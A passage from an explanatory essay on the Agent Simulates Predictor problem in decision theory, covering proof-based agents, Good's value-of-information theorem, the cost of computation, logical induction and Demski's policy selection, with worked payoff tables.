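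One objection to premise 5 is that an agent much more powerful than the predictor could simulate the predictor and do the opposite of whatever it predicted. It is then unclear why anyone should expect the predictor to be right, especially the first time the two meet. The agent would have to learn from experience that the predictor is reliable. The objection is sound for powerful agents in general, but Slepnev's agent takes both boxes whatever the simulation shows, and even a weak predictor can prove that.

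### Deciding before the simulation

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, denied premise 1, that the agent works out the prediction before it chooses. The proposal extends the safeguard of "playing chicken with the universe", in which an agent takes any action it proves it won't take. An agent with limited time needs this protection only until it has decided. Suppose that the useful proofs, that one box pays $1,000,000 and two boxes pay $1,000, have length at most *L*. If the agent also found a proof of that length that one box pays nothing, it could combine the two proofs about one-boxing into a proof that it won't take one box. The combined proof would be only slightly longer than 2*L*. So if the agent applies the safeguard to all proofs up to that length, and its axioms are sound, it will not come across the misleading proof before it decides. (A commenter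 noted that changing the protected length changes the agent's code, which might in turn make the useful proofs longer. Nesov agreed that this could happen.)

Nesov then applied the same trick to the predictor's conclusion. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box, and predicts one box only if it finds such a proof. Otherwise it predicts two. The agent reasons for a small number of steps, and if it discovers in that time that the predictor has predicted one box, it takes both. As long as the predictor's proofs are sound, the agent never discovers this, because its response would make the prediction false. The agent therefore doesn't know the prediction while it deliberates. It may still be able to prove that *if* it takes one box, the predictor will have predicted one box, and it can act on that proof as soon as it finds it.

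Dai objected that an agent which goes through all proofs up to some length must eventually find the one that retraces the predictor's computation. Nesov answered that the agent decides before it gets that far, using a very small part of its available computing power, and that this may also be what makes its decision simple enough for the predictor to prove. He suggested that gaining control over an event may just mean making it predictable only given one's own choice.

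Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov had no complete answer, since the post collects several uses of one trick and does not describe a full decision procedure. The post also lists as an open problem a formal proof that both sides settle on one box. A designer must also choose the number of steps. With too many, the agent finds out the prediction, and with too few, it may not find the conditional proof it needs. The right number depends on the predictor, and the designer may not know in advance which predictors the agent will meet.

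### The obstacle to stopping now

It would be better if the agent could tell when to stop thinking. To see why this is hard, suppose the predictor spends *T*₁ steps looking for a proof that the agent takes one box, and fills the closed box if it finds one. The predictor uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, while the agent uses Peano arithmetic alone and has *T*₂ steps, many more than *T*₁.

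An agent built to stop after *T*₀ steps, far fewer than *T*₁, can do well here if *T*₀ steps are enough to find some interesting proofs. It can reason that if it takes one box, a record of its brief deliberation is a short proof that it does. The predictor will find that proof, so taking one box pays $1,000,000. The agent doesn't need to know whether the predictor's extra axiom is true, only that the proof exists and the predictor will find it. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff in *T*₀ steps, so it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

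But an agent that always stopped after *T*₀ steps would do badly at anything that needs long thought. An agent should stop early here and think longer elsewhere, so it has to notice that this is a case for stopping. It would need to reason like this: "If I stop now and take one box, the predictor can prove that I do, and I get $1,000,000. If I go on thinking, the predictor won't be able to prove what I do, and I get at most $1,000."

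At a single point in its search, the agent must be able to prove both that the predictor could still prove what the agent does if it acted now, and that the predictor will reach no false conclusion in its *T*₁ steps. Without the second proof, the agent can't rule out that it will go on thinking, take both boxes, and find the closed one full because the predictor made a mistake. That would pay $1,001,000, so the agent could not conclude that stopping is best.

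The second proof is likely to come too late. Löb's theorem states that if a system proves "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true", it also proves *X*. A similar result holds for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if a system had short proofs that its longer proofs of any statement could be trusted, it could also prove false statements. A consistent agent therefore can't use a short general argument to establish that a much longer search is reliable. It can check the predictor's search step by step, but this takes at least as long as the search, and by then the agent has thought for too long for the predictor to follow. So it is very unlikely that any single proof length is both early enough and late enough.

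Logical inductors have better prospects because they can trust something without a proof. There is quite likely a period in which an inductor already expects the predictor to be right, even if the predictor uses stronger axioms, while the predictor can still anticipate what the inductor will do. It also helps if the agent settles as early as possible when it will decide, since it can then still choose to wait, but it can't undo having waited.

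### Limiting the use of proofs

Several readers of Slepnev's post wanted to change how the agent uses its results without limiting how long it thinks. These proposals deny premise 2, that the agent holds the prediction fixed once it has worked it out. One reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than *N* would leave it with only $1,000. The agent could prove this but not act on it, because its rule is to take the action with the highest proved payoff, however long the proof. Finding the long proof does harm only if the agent uses it. The reader suggested letting a proof refer to its own length, so that a short proof leading to $1,000,000 would beat a long one leading to $1,000. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that would do this whenever the situation called for it, but the formal agent in the post could not.

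Another reader proposed that the agent look for programs in the world that provably return the same answer as it does, replace each with the choice it is considering, and calculate the payoff. If the agent could prove that the predictor's program matched its own, it would treat the prediction as changing with its choice, even if it had already simulated the predictor. Slepnev thought this had the same flaw as an earlier, similar idea. The agent is in effect looking for a formula that gives its payoff in terms of its choice, and more than one formula can provably fit. If it first finds "the payoff is $1,000 whatever I do", it may take both boxes, which makes the formula correct. An unlucky search order could therefore make the agent fail even the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

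A third suggestion was to change the predictor so that it searches only for proofs of one-boxing, as FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation. Slepnev expected the agent to take both boxes anyway, because FairBot's kind of cooperation works only if both sides restrict their searches this way.

### Stronger axioms and oracles

Another approach is to give the agent stronger axioms, so that it can trust the predictor without running it, like the ZFC agent that took one box against a predictor using Peano arithmetic. In *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, the ZFC agent still takes one box when the predictor also has every true axiom of the form "every whole number has this property", where a program can check the property for any given number. No program can list all these axioms, so an imaginary device called an oracle supplies them.

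The post mentions that limited proof searches can replace the oracles if one side's limit is much higher than the other's. In either version, the agent succeeds only when the predictor can deduce more than the agent can. This denies premise 1, that the agent works out the prediction before it chooses, but only by changing the puzzle. When the agent can deduce more than the predictor, as in Drescher's version, it still gets $1,000.

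Another problem arises if the agent assigns the predictor's axioms a high probability instead of being certain of them. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that the agent takes one box, so the agent may treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent and expect to find the closed box full.

### Whether the problem is fair

Premise 7, that the agent with the lower payoff has a worse way of deciding, is reasonable only if the comparison is fair. No decision theory does well on every possible problem. For instance, someone could offer a prize only to agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and an agent that failed to win it would not be any less rational. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to the agent's choice. In *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong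 questions whether this defence covers Drescher's puzzle. The predictor there can follow only agents whose reasoning is simple enough, so it may get the others wrong, and the payoff then depends on how an agent chooses as well as what it chooses.

Drescher's agent takes both boxes, as the predictor correctly expects. By the standard of Yudkowsky and Soares, this agent has no complaint, because it gets what any predictable two-boxer would get. Leong's objection applies instead to an agent that takes one box after reasoning too complicated for the predictor to follow, and finds the box empty. That agent made the choice the predictor rewards and lost only because of how it reached that choice.

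An agent with enough computing power to run the simulation can still win. Suppose the agent always does so and then follows one of four rules. The predictor is right whenever the agent's rule allows a correct prediction.

| Rule | Payoff if the closed box is full | Payoff if it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the simulation shows | $1,000,000 | Does not arise |
| Take both whatever the simulation shows | Does not arise | $1,000 |
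| Do what the predictor predicted | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Do the opposite of what the predictor predicted | $1,001,000 | $0 |

The last rule makes any prediction wrong. If the predictor fills the box with probability *y* for an agent that follows this rule, the rule is worth $1,001,000 × *y* on average. That is more than $1,000,000 only if *y* is above 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. A predictor that fills the box only when it can prove that the agent will one-box would never fill it for this agent. With that predictor, the best rule is to take one box whatever the simulation shows. An agent that follows this rule loses nothing by being able to run the simulation, provided the predictor can tell that the result won't affect its choice. Drescher's agent loses the million because of how it uses its computing power.

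Dai replied to Leong that there was little point in ruling the puzzle unfair, because it captures something about real bargaining and seems solvable without doing worse on other problems. Dai had in mind the number game in which a person writes 9 and a machine, which can predict the person's choice, writes 1. (Soares and Fallenstein credit this game to Slepnev, but Dai could not find it in the post they cite and believed it was Dai's own.) *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that, to win, the person needs to know only that the machine is a very good predictor. The post calls it unsatisfactory that an agent can do worse because it predicts better.

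Leong replied that real situations can be unfair too, and suspected that an agent good at such problems would be bad at others. Dai answered that if one decision theory does well on problems like Drescher's and another does well on the rest, an agent could do well on both by first working out which kind of problem it faces and then using the appropriate theory. This assumes that the agent can identify the problem with little computation. The predictor has to follow that reasoning too, and the proof-searching agent that tries to decide whether to stop gets stuck at this step.

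Another contributor to the discussion had defined three classes of fair problem for updateless agents: single-player games drawn as decision trees, programs with access to an oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. The contributor found that Drescher's puzzle fitted none of them. None covers ordinary programs with limited time, and the contributor considered it an open question whether a suitable class for such programs exists.

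The best defence of the puzzle's fairness in that discussion relies on a long series of such encounters. The predictor is a logical inductor, and both it and the agent have enough computing power to know everything that happened in earlier encounters. If the agent keeps following some policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's code. Payoffs then depend on the policy alone, as the fairness standard requires. This answers Leong's objection for an agent with a stable pattern of behaviour, but not for one that meets an unfamiliar predictor once, with no similar cases for the predictor to learn from.

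### When the choice happens

The predictor foresees the agent's choice, but the agent compares its options as if the prediction would be the same whatever it chose. When it considers taking one box, it therefore imagines a predictor that wrongly expected it to take both. Some readers thought this made the puzzle contradict itself, but the mistake never happens, since the agent takes both boxes and the prediction is correct.

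One of these readers suggested that the agent has already chosen before it runs the simulation. If the simulated predictor has reached a firm conclusion about the agent, then the agent's choice must already be determined. The question of what it should have chosen at that earlier point is the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Drescher's description supports this reading, because the agent's rule is to find out the prediction and then do whatever pays best given it. Taking both boxes pays best either way, so anyone who knows the rule knows the choice before the simulation starts.

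The same fact makes the simulation useless to the agent in this problem, because neither result would change what it does. Whether the agent could have chosen a different rule depends on how it is built. Slepnev's agent could not, because its programmer fixed both the length of its search and how it uses the results. An agent able to choose how long to think could skip the simulation and take one box, but it would get the million only if it made that choice through reasoning the predictor could follow.

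## What further thought is worth, and when it has a price

An agent that skips a free simulation turns down information, which a basic theorem of decision theory implies it should never need to do. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

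### Why free information should not hurt

Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a horse. A gambler can bet $1 at even odds and gives the horse a 45% chance of winning. The bet would lose 10 cents on average, so the gambler stays out. Now a tipster offers a free forecast. The gambler thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse's chance is 70% if the forecast is a win and 20% if it is a loss. By betting only if the tipster forecasts a win, the gambler makes ½ × $0.40 = $0.20 on average.

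For the general proof, let f(*k*, *j*) be the probability of learning result *k* multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that result. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for every result, so its expected utility is

maxⱼ Σₖ f(*k*, *j*).

An agent that learns the result first can pick the best act for each one, so its expected utility is

Σₖ maxⱼ f(*k*, *j*).

For every result, the best act given that result does at least as well as the act the first agent picked. So learning first is worth at least as much, on average, as choosing now. It is worth strictly more unless one act is best for every result.

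The proof uses the same f for both agents, so it assumes that making the observation changes only the agent's beliefs. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film where this assumption fails. Costello has to keep a match dry, but he uses it up by lighting it to check.

A predictor can violate the assumption even if nobody touches the boxes. In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Skyrms describes, the experimenter offers a look inside the closed box before the choice and warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Suppose they are right 60% of the time. By the evidential rule, taking only the closed box without looking is worth $600,000. An evidential reasoner who looks will take both boxes whatever is inside, so looking is worth 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $1,001,000 = $401,000. The reasoner therefore refuses the free look.

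Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds in causal decision theory. A causal reasoner treats the contents of the box as fixed and takes both boxes whether or not it looks. An agent that regards the contents as depending on its decision procedure can't use this defence, but looking does it no harm if it will predictably take one box whatever it sees. The theorem assumes that the state of the world does not depend on whether or how the agent will use the information, and this assumption fails here.

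*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists a related condition for the theorem, act-state independence, which means that the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states. When there is a predictor, the state can depend on the agent's whole plan for responding to what it learns.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a common view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem just involve a hidden cost of learning. One could count the $199,000 that the evidential reasoner would lose by looking as such a cost, and the theorem would survive. But an agent would lose this money only if it would act on what it saw, whereas it would bear a fee or an hour's delay either way.

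### Thought that costs only time

A calculation can change an agent's beliefs even though it involves no new observation. Skyrms extends Good's theorem to learning by pure thought, on the condition that the agent trusts its later opinion. That is, the agent's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement probability *p*, must be *p*. Ulysses fails this condition before he meets the sirens, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe but doesn't regard that later belief as evidence that they are. If the condition holds, the agent's current probability is the average of the probabilities it might have later, and thinking first cannot lower its expected utility.

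*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) applies the usual definition of the value of information to facts that an agent could in principle compute. Someone who lacks the time to work out a safe's combination can gain by learning its first 20 digits, or by buying a faster computer.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and continues optimally, minus the cost of the computations involved. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

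*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) builds a formal model on this idea. Each computation costs *c*, and when the agent stops computing, it takes the option that looks best. The expected net value of a way of thinking is E[*M* − *cN*], where *M* is the expected utility of the best-looking option when the agent stops and *N* is the number of computations. The paper proves that an agent using the best way of thinking performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by *c*. If complete knowledge of the options would be worth $500 and each computation costs $1, the agent should expect to perform at most 500 computations.

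They also found an upper limit on the number of simulations worth running in a simple case, where an agent chooses between two options. One has a known value between 0 and 1. The other is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent initially regards every success rate as equally likely. Each simulation of the second option produces one success or failure. If each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.001, the best policy never runs more than 247 of them.

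In this model, computations reveal how good the options are without changing their value, and the only loss from running a computation is *c*. These assumptions are reasonable for a chess program choosing which lines of play to examine, but they leave out cases where a predictor will fill a box only if it can follow the agent's reasoning.

Even when thinking is free, an agent can go wrong by deciding one step at a time whether to keep thinking. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and delay its choice a little longer. Good's theorem seems to favour waiting every time, in which case the agent never acts. In another of Skyrms's examples, a demon predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts money in the other. Whichever box the agent leans towards, the other starts to look better. If the agent might never settle, it may do better to choose at once. Skyrms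 concludes that an agent must compare whole strategies of deliberation, including the risk that a strategy never reaches a decision.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares whole programs because working out which computation to do next is itself a computation, and may be harder than the original problem. It looks for the best program that a given machine could run across the situations the machine will face. Another reason to compare programs is that how a program reaches its choice affects whether a predictor can foresee that choice.

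### Being known to be informed

Information can also hurt a player in an ordinary game if the other player knows the player has it. Suppose an investor decides whether to put money into a business. At the same time, the partner who runs it decides whether to manage it steadily or gamble its funds on a coin that has already landed. The payoffs are as follows, with the investor's first.

| | Partner manages steadily | Partner gambles and guesses right | Partner gambles and guesses wrong |
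|---|---|---|---|
| Investor puts money in | 2, 6 | 0, 9 | 0, 0 |
| Investor stays out | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 0 |

A partner who hasn't seen the coin expects 4.5 from gambling and 6 from steady management if the investor puts money in. If the investor stays out, the partner expects 1.5 from gambling and 2 from steady management. The partner therefore manages steadily. The investor foresees this and puts money in, so the investor gets 2 and the partner gets 6.

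If the partner has seen the coin and the investor knows it, gambling pays the partner 9 or 3, which is more than steady management in either case. So the investor stays out, and the partner gets 3, half as much as before. The partner would have got 9 by looking at the coin in secret. The partner therefore loses because the investor responds to what the partner would do with the information. A promise to ignore the coin would help only if the investor believed it.

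Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) that such losses are possible in almost any game, unless one restricts in advance how the game may change. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses a variant of matching pennies in which one player tries to match the other's move and can buy a chance of learning it, while the opponent can opt out for a safe payoff. A small chance of learning the move helps the buyer, but above a certain threshold the opponent opts out and the buyer does worse.

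### A predictor of unknown type

In this invented example, further thought can both help and harm an agent. The agent faces either an ordinary Newcomb predictor, which fills the closed box if it predicts one-boxing, or a reversed predictor, which fills it if it predicts two-boxing. Which one it faces depends on a mathematical fact the agent has not yet computed, and it assigns probability 0.7 to the ordinary predictor and 0.3 to the reversed one. Both predictors predict correctly whenever they can derive the agent's choice, and leave the closed box empty whenever they can't.

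| What the agent does | Payoff with the ordinary predictor | Payoff with the reversed predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits now to one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Commits now to both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $301,000 |
| Thinks past the predictor's reach, then takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Thinks within the predictor's reach and follows a 90%-accurate answer | $900,100 on average | $900,900 on average | $900,340 |
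| Computes the type and acts on it, and the predictor can follow | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,300 |

The fourth row assumes that the agent's answer is right 90% of the time with either predictor, and that the predictor can retrace the agent's reasoning, including any mistakes. If the predictor is ordinary, the agent takes one box with probability 0.9 and gets $1,000,000. Otherwise it wrongly takes both, as predicted, and gets $1,000, for an average of $900,100. If the predictor is reversed, the agent takes both boxes with probability 0.9 and gets $1,001,000. Otherwise it wrongly takes one box, which is empty, and gets nothing, for an average of $900,900.

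An answer with accuracy *a* is worth

$700 + $999,600*a*

to an agent that follows it, so following it is better than committing to one box only if *a* is above about 70%. The agent already thinks the ordinary predictor 70% likely, so a less accurate answer wouldn't improve on what it would do anyway.

If the predictor can follow the agent's calculation, finding out the type for certain raises the expected value by $300,300 compared with committing to one box, as we would expect from Good's theorem. If the predictor can't follow it, the same calculation lowers the expected value by $699,000. The agent may know just as much in both cases, but in the second it learns how to respond to a box that its own reasoning caused to be empty.

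The predictor can sometimes predict the agent without repeating its whole calculation, if it knows that the agent will act on the correct answer and knows what that answer is. The predictor's builder might have stored the answer in its code, or the predictor might have a faster way to find it. This can make a long calculation easy to predict, though even a short one can be hard if the predictor lacks a fact that the calculation depends on.

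How much an agent loses by thinking longer also depends on what the predictor assumes when it can't derive the agent's choice. If it assumes one-boxing, the ordinary predictor fills the box and the reversed one leaves it empty. An agent that thinks too long for either predictor to follow and then takes both boxes can expect 0.7 × $1,001,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $701,000, slightly more than it would get by committing to one box. If the predictor assumes two-boxing instead, the same strategy is worth $301,000. Thinking too long for the predictor to follow therefore loses money only if the predictor treats such agents worse than agents it can follow.

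Ahmed and Salow defend advice that fits the example better than "look before you leap". They say an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. An agent that can choose any rule linking its act to the answer can also choose to do the same thing whatever the answer, so having the extra rules can't make its best option worse. Here, the possible rules include "take one box whatever the type" and "take one box if the predictor is ordinary and both if it is reversed". The advice works with a predictor as long as the predictor responds to the rule the agent adopts. It fails if just being able to adopt complicated rules makes the agent too hard to predict.

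### Thought that can wait

Much of what an agent might think about doesn't affect its choice of boxes. Suppose a bookmaker will also pay the agent $200 for saying whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. The agent can commit to one box, let the predictor derive that choice, and then compute the digit. Its expected total is $700,200, the same as if it had known the digit from the start. Computing the digit first would gain it nothing and would be risky, because a predictor that couldn't tell whether the digit would affect the choice would leave the closed box empty.

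The agent can also postpone a calculation about the predictor if the result would not change its choice, as with the simulation in Drescher's puzzle. The best choice does depend on the predictor's type, but if the predictor can work out that type, the agent can adopt the rule of computing it and acting on the result. There is a conflict only when further thought would change which policy is best and the predictor can't reproduce the result of that thought. The agent must then give up either the improvement in its policy or its influence on the prediction.

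Calculations aren't always easy to sort into these two groups. A proof about prime numbers might seem irrelevant to the boxes until the agent notices that the predictor's type depends on it. Before postponing a calculation, the agent needs at least a rough idea of which decisions it could affect, and forming that idea also takes thought.

### Choosing when to stop

Suppose the agent can stop at several points while working out the type, and it follows the best answer it has when it stops. The predictor has a budget, which is the number of steps of the agent's reasoning it can retrace. The last column of the table shows the expected value if this budget is equally likely to be 500, 5,000 or 50,000 steps.

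| Steps of thought | Accuracy of the answer | Value if the predictor can follow | Value with the uncertain budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No answer, so the agent takes one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| 100 | 80% | $800,380 | $800,380 |
| 1,000 | 90% | $900,340 | $600,340 |
| 10,000 | 100% | $1,000,300 | $333,633 |

If the agent knows the predictor's budget and thinking has no other downside, it should stop thinking at the last point the predictor can follow. That point is 100 steps for a budget of 500, 1,000 for a budget of 5,000, and 10,000 for a budget of 50,000. If the budget is below 100 steps, the agent should commit to one box immediately.

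When the predictor has plenty of computing power, the ordinary cost of thinking may instead determine when the agent should stop. At $12 a step, going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would cost $108,000 and make the decision worth only $99,960 more, so the agent should stop at 1,000 steps even if the predictor could follow all 10,000.

An uncertain budget makes it better to stop early. In the example, the average budget is 18,500 steps, so an agent that planned for the average would complete all 10,000. It would then exceed the predictor's budget two times in three and expect only $333,633. The best plan is to stop after 100 steps, which every possible budget covers. (The last column allows for an agent that doesn't know it has gone too far. It still follows its answer, and so sometimes takes just the empty box.)

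More generally, suppose stopping now is worth *V*₁, and stopping at the next point would be worth *V*₂ if the predictor can still follow. Ignoring the $1,000 box, the agent should continue only if the probability that the predictor can still follow is above *V*₁/*V*₂. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 requires a probability of about 89%, but in the example it is only 67%. The threshold is high because the agent would risk about $800,000 to gain about $100,000. If its first answer had been much worse, it would have had more reason to take the risk.

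The agent may learn the budget with little computation, for example if the predictor's code contains an explicit limit on the number of steps. If learning the budget requires a long analysis of the predictor, that analysis may use up the budget. Estimating the budget is even harder when the predictor is also deciding how long to think, as in Chicken, because its budget may then depend on what it expects the agent to do.

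## Choosing a policy early and letting it think later

An agent that picks one moment to stop thinking must give up either its later thoughts or some of its influence on the predictor. Policy selection is an attempt to keep both by splitting the decision in two. The agent thinks briefly and chooses a program, which then acts on the results of much longer thought. A predictor that can follow the brief first stage knows which program the agent will run, even if it can't follow everything the program does. To compare programs this early, the agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't had time to check, and logical induction is one way to produce them.

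### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. The prices change step by step while a slow process lists theorems. By step *n*, for example, the process might have listed everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters. A good reasoner should price many theorems correctly before they appear on the list.

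A trader is a program that places orders at each step based on the prices so far. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share at every step. If the proof appears at step 100, the trader has risked at most $50. Every share it buys after that earns a certain 50 cents, so its gains grow without limit.

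A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose it is a theorem that at least one of two statements is true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares in each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Roughly, a trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to work out its orders for step *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The main theorem is that a program can generate such a market for any process that lists theorems.

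The construction has to handle statements about the market itself, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that goes from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm merges more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which that combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

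### Guarantees for the long run only

Each price in a logical inductor eventually settles, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. This alone is a weak guarantee, because an algorithm that gave every statement probability 0 until it found a proof, and then switched to 1, would also get every theorem right in the end.

The more useful guarantee covers statements that are easy to write down but hard to prove. If a fast program can generate a sequence of theorems, the inductor's price for the *n*th theorem at step *n* approaches $1, even if the proof won't appear until much later. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make at least a cent. It could repeat this forever with a small initial stake, so it would exploit the market.

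For example, suppose a very slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. An inductor learns to expect one of those three results for the *n*th input by step *n*, without running the program. When it finds no useful pattern, it learns the frequencies, and assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of pi is 7. An agent's choice and a predictor's forecast are also results of programs, so an inductor can learn how they are correlated before it has time to compute either.

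All this holds only in the long run, and the proofs give poor bounds on how long that is. An inductor can misprice everything for its first million steps and still satisfy the definition, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of mistakes. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write in *Understanding Trust* that an inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". This is a serious drawback for an updateless agent, which relies on its early beliefs to choose a policy.

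### Policy selection as an algorithm

Demski sketched the two-stage method in *Predictable Exploration* (2017) and defined it more fully later that year in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent faces a numbered series of decision problems and has time to run an inductor for *n* steps on the *n*th one. Pₙ denotes the prices after *n* steps. A function f picks an earlier step *m* = f(*n*), with *m* much smaller than *n*. Demski's example is f(*n*) = log *n*. The agent then does the following:

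1. It runs the inductor for *m* steps.
2. For each program *p* on a list Πₙ of possible policies, it uses Pₘ to estimate the expected utility of having *p* as its policy, and chooses the program with the highest estimate.
3. It continues the inductor to step *n* and gives Pₙ to the chosen program, which returns an act.

The formula for the second step is

best policy = argmax over *p* in Πₙ of Eₘ[U(*x*) | f(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p*],

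where Eₘ is the expectation according to Pₘ and U(*x*) is the utility in problem *x*. The formula uses *x* instead of *n* because *n* may be too large a number for the early market to have any prices for statements about it. Suppose f is the logarithm to base 2, rounded down. An agent facing problem 1,048,576 then chooses its policy at step 20. It would choose at the same step for every problem up to number 2,097,151, so it looks for a program that does well on average across all of them. The program can take account of the actual problem number when it runs.

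Demski lets the list of policies grow with *n* so that it eventually includes the best one, but the list must not grow too fast. An agent that picks the highest of many rough estimates tends to pick one that is too high. A trader can correct this by betting against all the policies near the top, if it has time to find them.

One policy on the list is to take whichever act has the highest expected utility according to Pₙ. An agent that chooses this policy behaves as if it had no first stage. Another policy is to take one box regardless of Pₙ. The first stage can therefore leave the decision entirely to later thought, settle it at once, or let it depend on a few particular results.

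A follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), compares this method with UDT 2, a successor to Dai's UDT 1.1. Like policy selection, UDT 2 chooses among programs instead of input-output tables, but it decides for itself how long to think before choosing. This difference matters less than one might expect, because a policy selector can choose a program that thinks for longer and then picks another policy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had asked whether policy selection gets any problem right that UDT 2 gets wrong. Demski knew of none, and thought the advantage of policy selection was that it is precisely defined, with f determining how updateless the agent is.

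Letting the agent decide when to choose a policy doesn't remove the need for good early beliefs. An agent with poor beliefs should wait, but it will wait only if it can tell that its beliefs are poor. Logical induction doesn't guarantee that ability at short times either.

### Experiments that a predictor can foresee

The agent also needs a way to learn what its policies are worth. In the five-and-ten problem, one option gives a reward of 5 and the other gives 10. An agent that started out believing the second option gives −10 would never take it, so it would never discover its mistake. The usual remedy is exploration, or occasionally choosing at random. A policy selector explores by sometimes picking a random program from its list, so it eventually learns that taking the 10 is better.

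Ordinary exploration can mislead an agent that faces a predictor. Suppose an agent usually takes both of Newcomb's boxes, but a random draw occasionally makes it take only one. The predictor can't foresee the draw, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent learns that taking one box pays nothing. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent tries to imitate the agent but can't anticipate a random defection, so defecting looks profitable and the agent ends up always defecting. The post also warns that an agent that makes many decisions may do something disastrous while exploring.

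In policy selection, the draw is random only relative to the early stage. Demski bases it on mathematical statements constructed so that Pₘ cannot predict them, much like the statement about its own price. A predictor that runs the inductor for longer can work out the draw, see that the agent will take one box this time, and fill the box. So the agent learns what it gets when it predictably takes one box, as it needs to. But it may still try out a disastrous policy.

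### Agent Simulates Predictor in two stages

With logical inductors, the two sides in Agent Simulates Predictor differ only in running time. The agent runs for *n* steps and the predictor for *k* = g(*n*) steps, where *k* is less than *n* but well above *m*. For example, suppose *n* is 1,048,576, *m* is 20, and *k* is the square root of *n*, or 1,024. The agent chooses its policy at step 20, the predictor makes its forecast at step 1,024, and the agent's program acts on the beliefs from step 1,048,576.

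Demski considers two predictors. The first puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it gives at least 95% probability to the agent taking one box. The second puts in an amount proportional to that probability, so if it forecasts 60%, it puts in $600,000.

An agent that chose its act directly from Pₙ would take both boxes, as Drescher's agent does. The policy selector doesn't yet know the forecast when it chooses at step 20, but it may have learned from earlier problems which forecasts go with which policies. The table shows the average payoffs once the predictor has learned how often each policy takes one box.

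| Policy chosen at step *m* | Payoff with the 95% cut-off | Payoff with the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take one box 96% of the time, and otherwise both | $1,000,040 | $960,040 |
| Work out what is in the box and take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the cut-off, the agent does best by taking one box slightly more than 95% of the time. The predictor always fills the box, and the agent sometimes gets the other $1,000 as well. The program must make this second draw hard to predict even at step *k*. Otherwise, the predictor would empty the box whenever the agent was about to take both. With the proportional rule, an agent that takes one box with probability *q* gets

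$1,000,000*q* + $1,000(1 − *q*)

on average, so it should always take one box.

An agent that exploits the cut-off by taking one box 96% of the time earns an extra $40 on average, but loses $1 million whenever the predictor's estimate falls below 95%. If that happens more than once in 25,000 times, always taking one box is better.

The policy selector can decide early and still think later, unlike a proof-searching agent that stops early. It can choose a program that takes one box whatever happens and uses the remaining steps to compute a digit of pi for the bookmaker.

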